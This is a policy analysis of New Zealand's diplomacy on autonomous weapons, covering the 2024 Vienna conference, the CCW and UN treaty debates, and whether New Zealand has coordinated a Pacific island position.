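No New Zealander moderated or sat on a panel at the 2024 Vienna conference. Ministers and officials opened it with two high-level panels, on whether humans are losing control and on how to move forward. Four expert panels followed, on the future of conflict; human control and accountability under the law; human dignity and the ethics of algorithms; and relations between people and technology. An Austrian official moderated each expert panel with a foreign colleague. The programme in Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2024 Vienna Conference on Autonomous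 Weapon Systems* shows that these colleagues came from the Netherlands, Sierra Leone, the Philippines and Costa Rica.

New Zealand spoke from the floor instead, as did 55 other states, including China, Russia, the United States and Kiribati. RNZ's *New Zealand continues to call for ban on war robots* (2024) quotes the New Zealand delegate as saying, "We hope the international community can take the right turn at this crossroads." The line echoed the opening remarks of the Austrian foreign minister, Alexander Schallenberg, who had said that "we must not miss the right turn".

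The conference ended with a Chair's Summary, which Austria wrote and did not put to a vote. Austria then invited the states present to associate themselves with its "key points", and planned to send it to the UN Secretary-General for his report on autonomous weapons, according to Article 36's *Vienna Conference*. Jikita de Schot, an MFAT policy officer, told the GGE at its second session of 2024 that New Zealand had endorsed the summary. The ministry's current web page on autonomous weapons mentions New Zealand's endorsement of the American declaration but not its endorsement of the summary.

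The summary's main finding is a "strong convergence" on the two-tier approach. According to the summary, as quoted in *Strong Support at Conference for 'Killer Robot' Regulation* (Klare, 2024), states should explicitly prohibit systems that nobody can use lawfully "or that are ethically unacceptable" and "appropriately" regulate all others. New Zealand endorsed the summary at about the same time as MFAT made its May 2024 submission, so the "or" suggests that the submission's narrower wording was loose drafting.

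States converged on two tiers but did not agree on their contents. A government that thinks existing law is sufficient can accept a ban on unlawful weapons without giving anything up, because it considers them already banned, but governments disagree about which weapons are unlawful. In den Bosch told the conference that some delegations at the GGE's March session had insisted on a precise definition, while others wanted only a general description and still others wanted neither. Some also saw no need for new law.

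The summary also calls the targeting of people "a most pressing ethical issue", according to Stop Killer Robots' *Vienna conference affirms commitment to new international law*, but that wording does not propose a ban. Austria, speaking for itself, went further and told the UN that states must prohibit weapons that target people in ways that violate human dignity. New Zealand could endorse the summary without taking that position.

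The organisers acknowledged that the conference had not settled exactly how to regulate the weapons, and the Austrian diplomat Andreas Bilgeri wrote soon afterwards that states would have to negotiate the details of both tiers. Human Rights Watch's *Resounding Support for a 'Killer Robots' Treaty* (2024) urged governments to start those negotiations. Later events support the more cautious reading. The GGE built its rolling text on two tiers, but in November 2026 the CCW's parties could not even agree to mention prohibitions and restrictions in the group's new mandate.

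The states in Vienna also disagreed about where to negotiate. Klare concluded that most participants favoured abandoning the CCW, and listed New Zealand among the states that supported negotiating a treaty. New Zealand did support a treaty, but MFAT also promised to remain active in the GGE, so New Zealand was not abandoning the CCW. The country's four Five Eyes partners, Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States, preferred to keep the discussion in the CCW, as did Italy, Japan and Turkey.

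The United States had held its own meeting six weeks earlier, on 19 and 20 March, at the University of Maryland. Some 150 people attended from nearly all of the 52 countries behind the American declaration, according to Arms Control Today's *Diplomatic Debate Over Autonomous Weapons Heats Up*, which describes the two events as "dueling assemblies". Whether New Zealand sent anyone to Maryland is unconfirmed, but it endorsed both the American declaration and the Austrian summary. Its reasons for staying close to both sides are partly practical. A briefing to ministers that January, reported by RNZ, said the country needed to keep its access to technology important for working with its security partners. Austria called the American process "complementary and valuable".

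### After Vienna

New Zealand took on a larger role in April 2026, when it co-hosted a two-day meeting on non-proliferation and disarmament with the Philippines and Australia in Manila. The ASEAN Regional Forum's *Schedule of ARF Meetings and Activities* lists New Zealand's Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade as one of the three contacts. The forum is a security dialogue between South-East Asian states and outside powers, including China, Russia and the United States. The meeting covered disarmament in general, but the organisers added autonomous weapons to the agenda. It is not known which of the three hosts proposed this.

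Kmentt explained at the meeting why Austria also works through the General Assembly. He said that few countries are developing autonomous weapons, but that the weapons will be cheap and spread easily, so every region will face the consequences. He invited all the states present to attend the Review Conference that November, as observers if they were not members. That was probably the most the meeting could achieve, because the forum, like the CCW, works by consensus. In July the forum "welcomed the progress" of its disarmament meetings, according to ASEAN (2026), in a sentence that also covered disaster relief, counter-terrorism and maritime security.

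A more pointed forum followed in New York on 23 September 2026, during the General Assembly's high-level week. Nigeria, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Mexico and the Philippines sponsored it with the UN human rights office, the ICRC, the Future of Life Institute and The Elders, a group of former leaders. The Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons to begin* (2026) reports that ministers and UN officials urged states to start negotiating at the Review Conference. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the GGE's newly adopted report "is not the ceiling, it is the floor".

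New Zealand did not sponsor the forum, and whether it attended is unconfirmed. Its absence from the sponsors is noticeable because five of the six sponsoring governments had tabled the 2023 resolution with it, but Costa Rica, Ireland and Switzerland had also tabled that resolution and did not sponsor the forum either. Two months later, at the Review Conference, New Zealand and six other states proposed what the forum's speakers had asked for.

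## Has New Zealand coordinated a Pacific position?

There is so far no documentary evidence that New Zealand has coordinated a Pacific position on autonomous weapons. Several island states have called for a treaty, but the recorded outreach to them came from campaigners. New Zealand brought its Pacific neighbours together over other weapons in 2018, and it may have lobbied them privately about autonomous weapons since.

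### Why few island states take part in Geneva

Of the 12 Pacific island states in the UN, only Nauru is a party to the CCW. Elisuessen (2025) reported this in *Mobilising Pacific Voices on Autonomous Weapons at the UN General Assembly*, written for SafeGround, an Australian disarmament group. The UN disarmament office (UNODA) confirms it as of March 2025 in its membership list, *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW*. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives the same total number of parties for November 2026, so the other 11 states have probably not joined since and can attend the talks only as observers.

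Joining would not solve the staffing problem. Several island states have missions in Geneva, but Elisuessen says these work mostly on trade. New York is easier because all the island states there are full members of the General Assembly, but their diplomats cover several committees at once. Jeanne Wills, who represented SafeGround at the First Committee in October 2024, said Pacific countries were "rarely represented in the room".

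Ministries at home are small too. The Cook Islands, which is not a UN member, set up a national committee on humanitarian law in 2011, but its Ministry of Foreign Affairs says the committee has been inactive in recent years (*Cook Islands Participates in 5th Pacific Islands Roundtable on International Humanitarian Law*). *Strained missions* (Bhila, 2024) found similar difficulties among small states across the Global South, whose governments often cannot keep up with emerging issues and lack common positions on disarmament.

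### What the island states have done themselves

Kiribati has been the most active. It co-sponsored the General Assembly's resolutions on autonomous weapons in 2023 and 2024. At the Vienna conference in April 2024, it called a new treaty "the only way for Humanity to be safe from these weapons" (Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, 2024). It wanted to prohibit weapons whose artificial intelligence makes them impossible for users to understand or predict.

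The speaker was Christian Ciobanu, the foundation's policy director, who also advises Kiribati's UN mission on the treaty banning nuclear weapons. Relying on an outside adviser lets a small mission take part in more meetings, but makes it harder to tell how much of a speech came from its government. Ciobanu thanked Austria, adopted the Red Cross's definition of an autonomous weapon and welcomed the West African states' call for a treaty. He did not mention New Zealand or claim to speak for the Pacific.

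Kiribati and Fiji both wrote to the UN Secretary-General in 2024, and Automated Decision Research's *Overview of submissions to the UNSG report on lethal autonomous weapons* (2024) summarises their submissions. Kiribati fully endorsed the Vienna chair's summary and supported the Red Cross's views on what a treaty should prohibit. Fiji wanted negotiations to start immediately and produce a treaty by 2026. It wanted the treaty to ban systems that target people and systems that nobody can use with meaningful human control, and to limit where and for how long other systems operate.

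Eleven of the 12 Pacific island states voted for the 2024 resolution in the First Committee, according to Elisuessen, but only five had formally supported negotiating a treaty: Fiji, Kiribati, Micronesia, Papua New Guinea and Samoa.

The twelfth state is Nauru, which Elisuessen says "recorded a no vote". This more likely means that Nauru did not vote than that it voted against the resolution. Three states opposed the resolution in the committee, and Nauru was not among the three that opposed it later in the full Assembly. The committee's votes and abstentions add up to 177, so 16 of the UN's 193 members did not vote at all. A year later Nauru joined a call for negotiations, which would be odd for a state that had opposed the resolution. The committee's roll-call would settle the question.

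The islands' particular concerns come from what other countries' weapons have already done to them. The United States carried out 67 nuclear tests in the Marshall Islands over twelve years, according to SafeGround's *How Will Killer Robots Affect the Pacific Islands?*, and people still cannot return to some of the land. The ICRC's law and policy blog points out that bombs left from the Second World War make other land unusable and release toxic chemicals as they break down. Stop Killer Robots' *Pacific Island States and the Governance of Autonomous Weapons Systems* reports that island states have connected this history to autonomous weapons. It lists the testing and use of weapons in the region by other states and armed groups among the issues that island states should develop further.

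Palau's vice-president, Uduch Sengebau Senior, made the environmental case at the Manila meeting in December 2023. She said Palau's economy depends on its marine life and that autonomous weapons are "a clear and present danger" to that balance, according to RNZ's *Palau makes stand against autonomous weapons revolution* (2023). The report does not explain why autonomous weapons would harm the sea more than other weapons. The worry about testing is easier to understand, because a state testing armed drones or underwater vehicles needs a lot of empty ocean.

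Sengebau Senior also acknowledged the crucial role of the United States in defending Palau. The United States opposes a treaty, which may help explain why Palau voted for the 2024 resolution but was not one of the five states that supported negotiations.

### The campaigners' outreach

SafeGround began contacting Pacific governments in September 2021. It started with states that had missions in Geneva and had signed the bans on landmines or cluster munitions, according to SafeGround's *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems and the Pacific*. None was active in the CCW talks. That December the group asked for advice from Tim Wright of the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, which had worked with Pacific states for years on the nuclear ban treaty. Wright said the islands were much better represented in New York, so SafeGround moved its effort there.

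SafeGround says it has approached 14 countries, including the Cook Islands and Niue. In October 2024 Wills contacted all 12 island missions in New York and spoke with representatives of six: Fiji, Kiribati, Palau, Tonga, Tuvalu and Vanuatu. She reported that no Pacific representative had ever disputed the need for a new legal instrument. That is encouraging for the campaign, but a diplomat without instructions is unlikely to argue with a visiting campaigner.

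Stop Killer Robots, to which SafeGround belongs, followed with a briefing paper for the region by Bhila and Elizabeth Minor. The paper urged island states to call for a treaty, help start negotiations in 2026 and develop their positions on subjects such as human control and a ban on anti-personnel systems.

The effect of this work is hard to measure. Elisuessen credits the move to New York with amplifying Pacific voices, but the General Assembly took up autonomous weapons in the same period, which gave the islands votes to cast and a report to contribute to. Fiji's submission asks for the two bans that the campaign wants most. New Zealand's policy lacks one of them, the ban on weapons that target people, so if anyone outside Fiji influenced the text, it was probably the campaigners rather than New Zealand.

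### Looking for New Zealand's hand

MFAT's disarmament strategy for 2024-2026 does not mention any work on autonomous weapons with Pacific neighbours, although they would be obvious candidates for the coalition that the Cabinet asked for in 2021. MFAT's objective on the subject is to work with "likeminded partners" in the UN and in talks on military AI. Elsewhere in the strategy, MFAT planned a workshop in Suva, Fiji's capital, to promote the Chemical Weapons Convention, and hoped for progress on the legacy of nuclear testing in the Pacific. The omission suggests that Pacific outreach on autonomous weapons was not a priority in early 2024, although diplomats do many things that are not in a strategy.

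New Zealand has brought Pacific states together to discuss weapons before. From 12 to 14 February 2018 it hosted the Pacific Conference on Conventional Weapons Treaties in Auckland, which the Australian government co-sponsored. The conference dealt with the Arms Trade Treaty and the bans on cluster munitions and anti-personnel mines, not with autonomous weapons. Tabuteau (2018), in *New Zealand hosts conventional weapons conference*, lists 14 Pacific countries as attending: 12 island states, New Zealand and Australia.

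The countries adopted an Auckland Declaration, in which they accepted the "clear moral and humanitarian rationale" for joining the ban on cluster munitions. Some that had not joined promised to consider it positively, according to the Convention on Cluster Munitions' *Asia-Pacific regional workshop on the CCM* (2018). The meeting shows that New Zealand can bring governments to a regional position when it wants one. It invited them, paid part of the cost and secured an agreed text. There is no record of a similar meeting on autonomous weapons.

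Other governments and organisations have hosted the more recent Pacific discussions. Australia and the International Committee of the Red Cross hosted the fifth Pacific roundtable on humanitarian law in Brisbane on 13 and 14 August, apparently in 2026. Representatives of 12 Pacific countries discussed the use of AI in armed conflict, among many other subjects. The Cook Islands Ministry of Foreign Affairs' account of the meeting mentions neither New Zealand nor a joint position on autonomous weapons. New Zealand co-hosted the disarmament meeting in Manila in April 2026, but that was for the ASEAN Regional Forum, a mainly Asian body. The Permanent Mission of Australia to the United Nations describes that work as building understanding with ASEAN partners.

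The closest thing to a common Pacific position is the joint statement that Brazil read in September 2025, which Nauru, Kiribati and Samoa signed along with New Zealand. The signatures do not show who approached whom. New Zealand may have asked the three island states to join, but so may Brazil, another signatory or a campaigner, and each of the three may simply have agreed with the text. By that November, Samoa was no longer on the list of signatories, while Nauru and Kiribati still were. If New Zealand was managing a Pacific group, it did not keep the group together for long, though Samoa may just have missed a deadline.

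In November 2026, New Zealand's closest partners were still outside the Pacific islands. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which relays reporting by the Guardian, lists Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama as the seven states that wanted a treaty negotiated within a year. The absence of Pacific island states proves little, since only Nauru could have joined the proposal as a party to the convention.

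Governments that coordinate a position usually leave a public record of it, because they want others to hear it. In July 2026, for example, Tonga made a statement at the UN on rules for cyberspace on behalf of the members of the Pacific Islands Forum, the region's main political body, which includes Australia and New Zealand. Australia aligned itself with the statement, according to the *Australian Statement on Norms, Rules and Standards* (2026) from the Permanent Mission of Australia to the United Nations. No equivalent statement on autonomous weapons has come to light.

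Other records could change this finding. The Cabinet papers behind the 2021 decision and its reconfirmation in 2024 may contain plans for the Pacific. MFAT's messages to its Pacific embassies, which New Zealanders can request under the Official Information Act, would show whether it asked governments for votes or signatures. An agreed regional text would most likely appear in the communiqués of the Forum's leaders and foreign ministers.

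### Australia's objections

Australia helped New Zealand organise the region in 2018, but the two governments disagree on autonomous weapons. In 2023 Australia told the General Assembly that "the time is not yet ripe" to negotiate a treaty (Human Rights Watch 2024). In its 2024 submission to the UN, Australia wanted states to agree on how existing law applies before they considered new law, and it opposed a separate negotiating process outside the CCW. According to Automated Decision Research, it also rejected a standard of human control, arguing that humanitarian law has "no express" requirement of that kind.

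Fiji and Kiribati were asking for exactly those things. In 2024 the region could have agreed with Australia on little more than that existing law applies and the talks should continue, and a statement without Australia would have made the split obvious. There is no evidence that New Zealand proposed a joint position and Australia refused, so the split would have been an obstacle for New Zealand but isn't a known reason why no position exists.

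Australia has since taken a constructive part in the talks but is not known to have supported a treaty. In April 2025 it still insisted that new law was unnecessary, according to SafeGround's *Australia and autonomous weapons* (2025). On 12 May it spoke for 21 states at the consultations in New York and praised the GGE's progress, in a statement published by the Permanent Mission of Australia to the United Nations (2025). Neither New Zealand, which spoke separately that day, nor any Pacific island state was among the 21. The group did include Germany and Luxembourg, which both support a treaty, so the statement was not a declaration against one.

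An Australian delegate was also one of four "Friends of the Chair" who helped the GGE's chair consult governments on the draft, according to *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, by the Permanent Representation of the Netherlands to the Conference on Disarmament. In a paper for the CCW's annual meeting that November, Australia (2025) remained "convinced that the CCW is equipped to address new weapons technologies". Automated Decision Research recorded that Australia spoke often at the GGE's session in March 2026. At the Review Conference in November, Australia joined the consensus to draft an instrument, but it is unconfirmed whether it would now accept a binding one.

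A statement from the whole Pacific Islands Forum would presumably need Australia's agreement. The island states could avoid that requirement by speaking through their own group at the UN, the Pacific Small Island Developing States. New Zealand could encourage this, but it is not a member of the group and could not sign their statement.
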